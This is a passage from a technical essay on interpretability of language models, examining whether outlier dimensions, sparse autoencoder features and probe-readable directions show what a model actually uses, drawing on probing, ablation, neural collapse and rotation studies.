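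The Gemma models hardly need the repair, because their dominant component holds less of the variance and their top features mostly recurred without it. Recurrence also depends on the training method. Penalizing the size of the z values discourages the sideways solution, because the two features in the example need a combined strength of about 167 to do what one aligned feature does with 100. With a suitable penalty, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction stayed almost as good.

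Even with the bypass, sparse autoencoders are not reproducible in general. The share of all features that recurs stays between 44% and 68% with or without it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% recurred in a much larger autoencoder for Llama 3, and concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a representation rather than a definitive list of what the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the information relevant to prediction and that the others have little effect individually. Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more likely to recur over the whole set, although this reversed at the very top of their ranking.

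### When leaving out the first token is enough

In some models, the dominant component comes mostly from the first token, so researchers can avoid the problem by excluding that token. Doing so reduces the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, and in GPT-2 the share falls to 4%. But the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen and at 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so other tokens in those models must also have extreme values. In Gemma-2-2B it falls to 15%, but only if all special tokens are excluded.

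The distortion also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant component accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recur without any repair. A measurement problem in the middle of a model may therefore not exist in the last layer, where a classification head takes its input.

Some publicly released autoencoders already avoid the distortion. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-2 first rescales every representation to the same length, and its content error is only 1.03 times its reported error. The typical ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models.

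### What the model loses without the dominant component

Delisle and Tan also edited the dominant component in the models themselves. They replaced its strength at every token with the average over all tokens, and then with the average for tokens at the same position in a text. Converted to perplexity, the results for five of the models are:

| Model | No edit | Average over all tokens | Average for the position |
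|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.9 | 113 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 100 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.2 | about 4,600 | 84.5 |

Replacing the component's value with its overall average works poorly, because that average is far too small for the first token and too large for the rest. Replacing it with the average for each position does almost no harm in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, which fits the view that massive activations act as constants. In these three models, the component distorts measurements far more than it affects how the model's output varies from one text to another.

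Qwen doesn't fit this description, because its perplexity with position averages is still more than six times the normal level. One likely reason is that its extreme values also occur at tokens such as punctuation marks, whose positions differ from text to text. The model would then depend on the component appearing at the right tokens, even if its size there never changed.

The dominant component carries little of the information a classifier needs. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four classification tasks, including the film reviews of SST-2, using representations averaged over the tokens of each text. In GPT-2, probes given only the dominant component averaged 38% accuracy, not far above guessing, while probes given the whole representation averaged 80%. Removing the component left accuracy at 80%. Results were much the same for the other seven models.

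This looks very different from the 91.69% that Rudman and colleagues got from one dimension of GPT-2 on SST-2. But they used the final token in the last layer of a fine-tuned model, while the probes used averages from the middle of a pre-trained one. Fine-tuning may have added information about the answer to a dimension that previously held little of it.

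## Does reading an answer from a dimension show that the model uses it?

Even if fine-tuning stores the answer to a task in one outlier dimension, the model may use other dimensions to produce its output. Rudman and colleagues read the answer from the outlier dimension and concluded that this dimension drives the model's decision. A hypothetical model with two dimensions shows how a dimension can always hold the right answer without affecting the output.

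### A dimension that the head ignores

In this model, positive film reviews have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 50, and negative ones have x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −50. The classification head computes

score = x₁ + w₂ · x₂

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The table shows what happens to a positive review if you replace its x₂ with the value from a negative review, for three possible weights.

| Weight w₂ | Score before the swap | Score after the swap | Accuracy of a threshold on x₂ |
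|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 100% |

If the weight is 0, changing x₂ never changes the answer. If the weight is 0.01, x₂ supplies a third of the score, but the answer is still "positive" after the swap. The swap changes the answer only if the weight is above 0.02. In all three cases, a threshold on x₂ is always right and x₂ has 2,500 times the variance of x₁. So you can't tell from the threshold's accuracy or the variance which of these models you have.

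The one-number rule is a probe that uses a threshold of this kind. Rudman and colleagues fitted it to labelled representations, and it is not part of the model's own computation. The rule is so simple that it is unlikely to compute the answer itself, which is a common worry about powerful probes. But the model may not use the information that even a simple probe finds, and researchers were already testing for this before the one-number rule existed.

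### Properties that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the roughly 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tracking tense would not help a model do the task on these pairs.

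They then trained a small network to tell past from present in other sentences, using only the model's representations. It was right 78–83% of the time across four models, compared with 50% for guessing. For models of the same four designs trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense, it was right 80–83% of the time. Results were similar for networks trained to tell whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

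Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%, still above chance. The sorting may also have been imperfect, because the rules for labelling tense matched the standard labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task removed that doubt. The models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task.

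A pre-trained model likewise starts fine-tuning with a lot of information that its new task may not need. But the label in the one-number rule differs from tense in these experiments because the label is the answer to the task. A model that gets 92% of film reviews right must use some information about the answer. It is still unclear whether the model uses the copy in the outlier dimension or another one.

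### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and removed the information that a probe had found. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer representations, and then took out the direction the probe relied on. For a direction w of length 1, this means

new h = h − (w · h) w

where h is the representation and w · h is its position along the direction. They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and went on until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. Finally, they let BERT name the word from the edited representation. BERT had seen the word in the text, so it was right 94% of the time before any edit.

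| Property | Guessing | Probe | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
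| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet BERT predicts words just as well after this information is removed. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and kept them afterwards. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's pre-training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4 points.

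Elazar and colleagues also report that a probe's accuracy has no correlation with the damage from removal. This broader claim is much weaker, because it rests on only six properties and uses raw accuracy. Raw accuracy makes names look easy to read, although the probe beats guessing by only 7 points. If you rank the properties by the gain over guessing instead, the rank correlation with the damage is about 0.77. The damage is also hard to interpret for grammatical relations, where removing 738 random directions does almost as much harm. Probe accuracy may well be a rough guide to whether the model uses a property, but the phrase boundaries show that it is not a safe one.

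### Ranking single dimensions

These experiments removed many directions at once. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied individual dimensions, which they call neurons. They took a multilingual version of BERT with 768 dimensions and ranked the dimensions by importance for properties such as tense, number and gender. They compared three rankings:

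- by the weights of a linear probe;
- by how well a second kind of probe, which assumes bell-shaped values, can predict the property from a few dimensions;
- by the difference between a dimension's average values in the two classes, with no probe at all.

The bell-curve probe's ranking was the best of the three for reading a property from a small set of dimensions, and the ranking by averages was usually the worst. The researchers then shifted the top-ranked dimensions from one class's average towards the other's and let the model continue. They counted a shift as successful if it changed only the relevant property of the predicted word, such as changing "sleeps" to "slept".

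Now the order was nearly reversed. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 dimensions from the ranking by averages succeeded for 40% of words, while shifting 140 from the bell-curve ranking succeeded for 16%. For Spanish gender in the second layer, the ranking by averages succeeded for 37% with 50 dimensions, and the bell-curve ranking for 25% with 80. Still, the rankings shared more dimensions than expected by chance, so the readable and influential dimensions overlap.

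By applying their rule to every dimension, Rudman and colleagues also ranked dimensions by how well a probe can read them. The top dimension in that ranking may not be the one that most influences the output. However, a dimension with a large spread is more likely to have a large difference between class averages, so the success of ranking by that difference could be evidence that outliers influence the output. But the test favours this second ranking, because the edit moves each dimension by a multiple of the difference between its averages and therefore changes the highest-ranked dimensions the most.

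### A truth probe in Gemma

Researchers have since repeated the comparison in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers told the model to answer "True" or "False" and to give the wrong answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's representations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice of answer is to it.

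The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not among those the model was most sensitive to. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12% of answers, and removing those high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

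This study is less damaging to probes than its title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model does rely on that direction. Removing a different set of 16 features, chosen by a ranking that also accounted for how active each feature is, changed almost as many (17.6%). The original ranking was flawed because it ignored activity. The equivalent mistake in a classification head would be to judge a dimension by its weight without considering how much its value varies. Ranking features by sensitivity alone did no better, changing 5.4% of the answers.

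### One direction that matters and one that does not

The closest recent parallel to the one-number rule comes from models trained on both images and text. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a single direction, the difference between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images. They removed this direction while the model answered text-only questions, and compared spatial tasks, such as following a described route, with formal logic tasks.

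In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the route task by 27.6 points and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. A probe along the direction also worked best at the layer where removal did the most harm, so the model used what the probe could read. The direction had this effect without being dominant, as it held only 0.14% of the squared length at that layer after the average representation was subtracted.

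BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images along separate paths, gave a different result. A probe restricted to one direction from the interpreting path was right 73% of the time, clearly better than with random directions, but removing that direction did not lower accuracy on spatial tasks more than on logical ones. Removing half of the direction from the generating path, however, lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logical ones. This direction was not purely spatial, because the same edit also lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 53.6 points.

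These directions each combine many dimensions, so none is an outlier dimension. But Zhang and colleagues used the same methods on both models and found that a readable direction mattered in one but not the other. An answer can likewise be read accurately from a single dimension whether or not the model uses that dimension.

### Wrong answers with the right one still readable

A model can give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from its representation, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models a simple memory task. A prompt states that the first key is "apple", continues with filler text, states that the second key is "banana", and then asks for the first key. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word from the list of possible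 answers. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer, from which the model computes its output, still found the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap with 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the prompt supports. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were correct only 35–53% of the time, about as often as guessing.

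They also tested whether the model uses the readable direction. Moving a representation along it, even by two standard deviations, changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, or two questions out of 80. But a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters normally gives different output probabilities for a question and the same question with cause and effect exchanged, and removing the direction shrank that difference by 96%. So the direction affects the output but doesn't determine the final answer by itself. Replacing the whole representation with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the same model's 42 errors, so the answer seems to depend on more than this one direction.

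### When the head is the only reader

None of this makes readability irrelevant. Karim and colleagues distinguish the information about the right answer that is available in a representation from the information that shows up in the model's output. The output depends on the prompt only through the representation, so a general theorem about information guarantees that

information in the output ≤ information in the representation

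A model can't get an answer from a dimension that doesn't contain it, so, as Ravichander and colleagues note, a negative probe result can mean more than a positive one. A failed probe is not quite proof, since a better one might have succeeded. For the same reason, the failures of the one-number rule are more informative than its successes. DistilBERT's principal outlier does little better than chance on film reviews, so it can't be supplying most of the answer by itself, whatever weight the head gives it.

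The successes are also better evidence that the model uses the dimension than the history of probing might suggest, because Rudman and colleagues looked at the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier. Many later blocks read from a middle layer's representation, and any or none of them may use the information in it. Only the classifier's head reads the last layer's representation, and training has adjusted the head to get this one task right.

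Training would also tend to give a well-separated outlier some weight. Suppose the head starts with all its weights at zero, the two classes are equally common and d is the difference between a dimension's average values in the two classes. With the usual loss for classification, one step of plain gradient descent gives the dimension the weight

w = η · d / 4

where η is the step size. This pushes the average scores of the two classes apart by w · d, or η · d² / 4. In the two-dimension model, d is 2 for x₁ and 100 for x₂, so after one step x₂ separates the scores 2,500 times as much as x₁ does. Adam, the method that most people use for fine-tuning, makes the first step about equally large for every weight, and x₂ would still contribute 50 times as much. A head that ignored x₂ completely would be a strange product of training.

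That argument assumes that the outlier separates the classes from the start of fine-tuning. If it starts to separate them only late, after the model has learned to solve the task with other dimensions, few errors remain to increase its weight. Rudman and colleagues applied the rule only to fine-tuned models, so their results don't show which happened.

There is also evidence that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read from its final layer. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models at different points in pre-training to see whether they preferred "are" to "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 of 143,000 steps, a probe on the last-layer representation of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could almost always tell whether the subject was plural, but the model's own choice of verb was at chance. The probe could learn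 any direction that separated singular from plural subjects, whereas the model's choice depended on the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" in its unembedding matrix, which did not yet point in such a direction.

The gap was largest early in training and later closed on several tasks. I expect it would close sooner in a classifier, because its head separates two answers rather than tens of thousands of tokens.

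For a head that computes a weighted sum, nobody has to guess. The share of the average difference in score between the classes that comes from dimension i is

wᵢdᵢ / (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₇₆₈d₇₆₈)

This calculation gives 0 for x₂ in the two-dimension model when the weight on x₂ is 0, and one third when the weight is 0.01. Anyone with the fine-tuned models could do the same calculation for the principal outlier.

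### What a faithful explanation has to establish

Philosophers have asked what makes an internal state represent something rather than just correlate with it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave reliably in ways related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

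Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink that was available at the printing works. A driver who steers by the map uses only the information about streets, so for that driver the map doesn't represent the ink. Similarly, the models of Ravichander and colleagues carried information about tense but didn't use it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the related point that information in a brain explains nothing about behaviour if it never reaches other parts of the system, even if an outside decoder could extract it.

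On film reviews, GPT-2's principal outlier clearly meets the information condition. It very probably meets the exploitability condition too, because a weighted sum with a large weight on one dimension works like a threshold on that dimension. The other two conditions depend on whether the head actually gives the outlier such a weight, which the accuracy of the one-number rule doesn't show.

Yetman also discusses Harding's (2023) criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman rejects it as a general requirement, but it gives a further reason to compare the one-number rule's answers with GPT-2's own. If the outlier dimension decides the label, its value should be on the wrong side of the threshold for the reviews that GPT-2 misjudges. If the value is usually on the right side for those reviews, as with the probe in Karim and colleagues' memory task, the dimension does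 not decide those cases. Matching errors would not prove that GPT-2 uses the dimension, though, because another dimension could have the wrong value on the same reviews.

A dimension can contribute to a score without being a faithful explanation of the decision. In the two-dimension model, x₂ has a weight of 0.01, so it contributes to every score, but giving it the opposite value never changes the answer. "Positive because of x₂" would therefore be false for every review. Saying that GPT-2 labeled a review positive because of its outlier dimension would be faithful only if swapping that dimension's value alone changed the label.

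## Is the outlier dimension special, or is the answer in many dimensions?

If one dimension of a fine-tuned model is enough to do the model's task, that dimension may be special, or it may be one of many that would work as well. Rudman and colleagues tested every dimension and found other good ones. The good dimensions tended to have high variance. A short calculation shows when a dimension's variance and accuracy should be correlated.

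### When a large spread predicts a good score

Suppose the two classes are equally common, their average values in some dimension lie D apart, and the values within each class have a standard deviation of s. Each class average is then D/2 from the overall mean, so

variance = D²/4 + s²

The first term comes from the difference between the classes and the second from differences within them. If the values in each class follow a bell curve, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages, and it is right with probability

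accuracy = Φ(D / 2s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

| D | s | Variance | Share of variance from the classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | 6% | 59.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 50% |

The third dimension has 20 times the variance of the first and is useless for the task. High variance predicts accuracy only if the classes themselves supply the variance. In fact, accuracy depends only on the share f that they supply:

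accuracy = Φ(√(f / (1 − f)))

You can also work backwards from a published accuracy to estimate f. GPT-2's principal outlier classifies 91.69% of film reviews correctly, which implies that about 66% of its variance comes from the difference between positive and negative reviews. BERT's principal outlier classifies 69.69% of QNLI examples correctly, which implies an f of about 21%. The dimension with BERT's fifth-highest variance reaches 89.66% on the same task, which implies about 61%. The estimate for DistilBERT's principal outlier on film reviews is about 1%. These estimates are rough because real values needn't follow a bell curve, but they explain how the principal outlier can be very accurate in one model and nearly useless in another.

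The formula could also explain the correlation between variance and accuracy without giving outliers a special role. If s is about the same in all 768 dimensions, a dimension with more variance must have a larger D and therefore a higher accuracy. The correlation would not hold for dimensions that vary a lot for some other reason, such as word frequency.

BERT's largest outlier seems to be a case of this kind, but it gained its extra variance during fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues report that the highest variance in BERT rose from 0.10 to 4.87 on average. If QNLI is typical, most of the added variance in that dimension was unrelated to the label, so fine-tuning must also have pushed texts of the same class apart.

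### How fine-tuning can spread the answer

There is a simple reason to expect the answer in many dimensions after fine-tuning. Take a text with the label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), to which the model currently gives a probability p of being positive. The change in dimension i that reduces the error fastest is

change in xᵢ = η · (y − p) · wᵢ

where η is the step size and wᵢ is the head's weight on that dimension. Positive texts move along the head's weights and negative texts move the opposite way. A new head usually starts with small random weights in all 768 dimensions, so the two classes begin to separate in all of them.

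LayerNorm makes the separation uneven across dimensions. If it comes just before the head, its learned multiplier γ affects each dimension twice, because it scales both the push on the dimension and the resulting move. With equal head weights, a dimension with a γ of 3 separates nine times as far as one with a γ of 1. With Adam, whose first steps are about equal for every weight, γ counts only once and the ratio is three. Adam also gives dimensions with small head weights about the same push as the others.

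This argument comes from the mathematics of training, and Rudman and colleagues did not measure any of it. Training changes the model's weights, which all texts share, so it can't move each representation freely. But if the argument is right, it supports the view that the head uses dimensions that carry the answer. Training adds label information to a dimension because the head has a weight on it, and adds it with the sign that improves the score. If a dimension held the label but the head did not use it, that information would have to come from another source, such as pre-training.

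The same argument makes it less likely that the head depends on one dimension alone. Suppose 64 dimensions each have D = 0.5 and s = 1, and vary independently within each class. Predictions from any one of them are correct 59.9% of the time. Their sum has D = 32 and s = 8, so predictions from the sum are correct 97.7% of the time, the same as for the single dimension with D = 4. A model could therefore reach this accuracy using the single dimension, the 64 dimensions, or a combination of them.

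### The limit in which every dimension has the answer

Researchers have studied an extreme version of this separation in image models. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven sets of images and kept going long after the networks had learned to label practically every training image correctly. They found four connected changes in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

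- representations of the same class shrink towards a single point, the class average;
- the class averages become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and as far apart in angle as possible;
- the head's weights line up with the class averages;
- the head's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

If two classes collapsed fully, each would become a single point, with the two points on opposite sides of the overall mean. Every s would be zero, so a threshold on any dimension where the points differed would classify every example correctly. A perfect score from one dimension would therefore not show that the dimension is special.

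Collapse would also settle how much each dimension contributes. The head's weight on a dimension would be proportional to D, so its share of the difference in score between the classes would be

Dᵢ² / (D₁² + D₂² + … + D₇₆₈²)

This is also its share of the total variance, since each dimension's variance would be D²/4. A dimension that only just met the variance criterion for an outlier would therefore supply 0.65% of the difference in score. It could do the task alone and still barely affect the model's answers. To supply more than half, it would need more variance than all the other dimensions together.

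Fine-tuned language models probably don't get this far. Rudman and colleagues trained for two to five passes through the data, while Papyan and colleagues used 300 or 350. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and on online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, fell in the first few passes and then stayed fairly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

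That result may understate the collapse in BERT's first-token representation, which the head usually takes as input. For MNLI, Hill and colleagues measured representations of 98,304 numbers, 768 for each of 128 tokens, and the first token's 768 could collapse further than the rest.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports an image model that collapses on its training images but not on test images. The one-number rule's scores come from validation examples, so the rule could score imperfectly even on a model that had collapsed in training.

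Models that predict the next word should collapse even less, because their representations have to distinguish many contexts. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examined 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, differences between contexts of the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance. The paper also proves that, when the choice is between two words, some spread has to remain if the right word depends on the context. A film-review classifier doesn't have to keep two positive reviews apart, so fine-tuning can move it much closer to collapse.

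### BERT with two of its 768 dimensions

*Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) gives the best direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves the answer in many dimensions. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT-base normally on eight GLUE tasks. At test time, they switched off the head's connections to all but two or three dimensions of the last layer. They did not fit a new threshold, so the answers came from weights the head had already learned.

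In a separate experiment, the researchers froze BERT's pre-trained layers and trained two new layers on top. The table gives accuracy for six tasks. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and in CoLA, it classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The scores for both are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Fine-tuned, all 768 dimensions | Fine-tuned, two chosen dimensions | Frozen layers, all 768 dimensions |
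|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 78.4 |
| QNLI | 88.7 | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| QQP | 90.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 |
| MRPC | 77.9 | 76.5 | 69.6 |
| RTE | 67.5 | 65.3 | 59.6 |
| MNLI | 83.2 | 75.1 | 54.5 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | 86.1 | 19.7 |
| CoLA | 53.1 | 54.3 | 0.0 |

Two dimensions of the fine-tuned model do better than all 768 dimensions of the frozen one on every task, by nearly 19 points on QNLI. So fine-tuning must have put most of the easily readable answer into the last layer, as expected from the argument about head weights. Pairs of dimensions from the layer before it do about as well on five tasks but much worse on MNLI, QNLI and RTE.

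The losses from using two dimensions are small, but some are larger than the variation between training runs. On QNLI, the pair scored 87.9, a little below the full model's range of 88.7 to 89.0 over five runs with different seeds. On CoLA and RTE, the pair's score is within the full model's range.

MNLI is the clear exception. It has three possible answers, and telling apart three class averages that don't lie on one line takes at least two dimensions. Adding a third dimension raised the score to 78.8. Fukuhata and Kano tried only 752 of the 75 million possible triples for this task, so a better one may well exist.

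The table gives the best pair out of thousands tried for each task. The researchers sampled 2,945 of the 294,528 possible pairs for the three largest tasks and 14,726 for the rest, ranked them on validation data, and then scored the winners on separate test data. The winners' validation scores were partly luck. The best pair for RTE scored 70.4 on the validation data but 65.3 on the test data, and the best for CoLA fell from 60.3 to 54.3. The test scores don't have this problem, but they show only that some pairs are good, and a typical pair may be much worse.

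In one version of the experiment, the team tried just 75 random triples of dimensions, and the best five scored 84.9–87.7 on QNLI and 92.9–94.3 on SST-2. If the answer were in one special dimension, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none of the 75 triples included it, and very little chance that five did. If one good dimension is enough to make a triple good, five good triples out of 75 suggest about 17 good dimensions out of 768. This is a crude estimate from a small sample, but it is hard to reconcile with the answer being stored in a single dimension.

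Fukuhata and Kano also listed five especially effective dimensions for each task, which they chose by removing one dimension at a time from the best triples. The eight lists have no dimension in common, and none includes BERT-base's original outliers, 308 and 381. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Rudman and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning adapts the same few outliers for different tasks. But the lists don't include variances, so some of the 40 dimensions may have become outliers during fine-tuning. Chance also strongly affects which triples rank highest when many are nearly equal.

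Even the effective dimensions don't always work well together. On MRPC, results for pairs drawn from the five ranged from 27.7% to 76.0%. Removing the other dimensions also removes any constant they added to the score, so a pair that separates the classes well can end up with its threshold in the wrong place.

Dropout seems to explain little of the redundancy. This training method switches off randomly chosen values at each step, which discourages a model from depending on any one of them. When Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT on MRPC without dropout, they found only slightly fewer good pairs than with it.

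### Rotating the space

So far a dimension has counted as a natural thing to test, but its position in the list is partly a matter of convention. Take one dimension with D = 4 and s = 1, and a second with D = 0 and s = 1 that varies independently. Rotating the two by 45 degrees gives

new x₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

new x₂ = (x₂ − x₁) / √2

Each new dimension separates the classes by 2.83 with a spread of 1, so each alone classifies 92.1% of cases correctly. Rotating 768 dimensions so that the signal from the one good dimension is shared equally among them would leave each with an accuracy of about 53%. The head's answers don't change if its weights are rotated too, so whether the answer is in one dimension or in all of them would depend entirely on the choice of axes.

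In trained models, though, the individual dimensions do differ from arbitrary directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why outliers line up with single dimensions. They measured kurtosis, which is higher when a few values in a list are much more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and should be about 3 if features point in random directions. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the representations was far higher, but it dropped to 3 when they randomly rotated those representations.

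The team tested whether LayerNorm caused the outliers, since it treats each dimension individually. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated space. They also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, but rotating all the matrices of a trained model hardly changed its predictions. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the representation and the blocks. These models learned as well as a normal one, and their representations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

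That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from directions between them. Elhage and colleagues did not prove that Adam is responsible, but their rotated models show that a language model can work equally well without outliers in single dimensions. Even if the answer is concentrated in one dimension of a trained GPT-2, it could be spread over hundreds in another model with the same abilities.

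*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that the representations of independently trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation, so the models don't share axes. One rotation, fitted to a single batch of representations, was enough to transfer features from one model to another. A few outliers could still line up with single dimensions while most of the content does not, so this finding need not conflict with the evidence for favoured axes. Fine-tuned versions of the same model, however, all start from the same pre-trained axes, so an outlier can recur at the same position with every fine-tuning seed.

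Being able to read an answer from one direction doesn't show that the direction is special. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used 400 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half factual questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, one direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, the same as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions. The task was easy, since a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 96%. In a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, a probe still separated the groups perfectly, but the direction that best separated them had changed, and its cosine similarity with the old one averaged about 0.45.

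### Neurons inside a block

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main meaning, which may seem to support the outlier view. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes estimates for Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons, up from 1.7% in Cammarata's 2023 attempt.

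Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. One of the essay's examples is a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Whether that is one meaning or several depends on how broad a description can be. Cammarata also calls the audit preliminary.

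Even if the estimates hold up, they concern Cammarata's neurons, which are intermediate values inside a feed-forward block, not dimensions of the representation. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 such neurons in each of its 48 blocks, while its representation has 1,600 dimensions.

The difference matters because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose the function turns negative values into zero, and two neurons have the values −1 and 1. The function turns these into 0 and 1. If you first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become 0 and 1.41, and the function leaves both unchanged. Rotating back then gives −1 and 1. Rotating the neurons changes what the block computes, so the choice of axes is not arbitrary.

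In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with the individual dimensions of the block's output, which the model adds to the representation. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that could reproduce the model's preference between two verb forms while all other units of that kind stayed at their average values. The set of neurons was about 100 times smaller than the set of output dimensions. With a better method of choosing neurons, around 200 reproduced the preference almost completely.

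Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function causes the gap. A classification head that computes a weighted sum has no such function between the representation and the score. The case for single neurons therefore gives little reason to treat a single dimension of the last layer as a unit of the model's computation.

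## What deleting, averaging or swapping a dimension can show

After fine-tuning, the answer may be readable from many dimensions, but the model may not use all of them. To find out whether it relies on a particular one, researchers have to change that dimension's value and see whether the output changes. They can set the value to zero (zero ablation), set it to its average (mean ablation), or replace it with its value on another text (a swap intervention). These edits test different things, and some of the disagreement about outlier dimensions comes from comparing results from different edits.

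### Removing outliers from pre-trained models

Kovaleva and colleagues removed an outlier dimension by setting its two learned weights, γ and β, to zero in the LayerNorm that ends each layer. Each layer then outputs zero in that dimension for every token. In a 12-layer model, this changes 24 parameters per dimension, far less than 0.0001% of the total.

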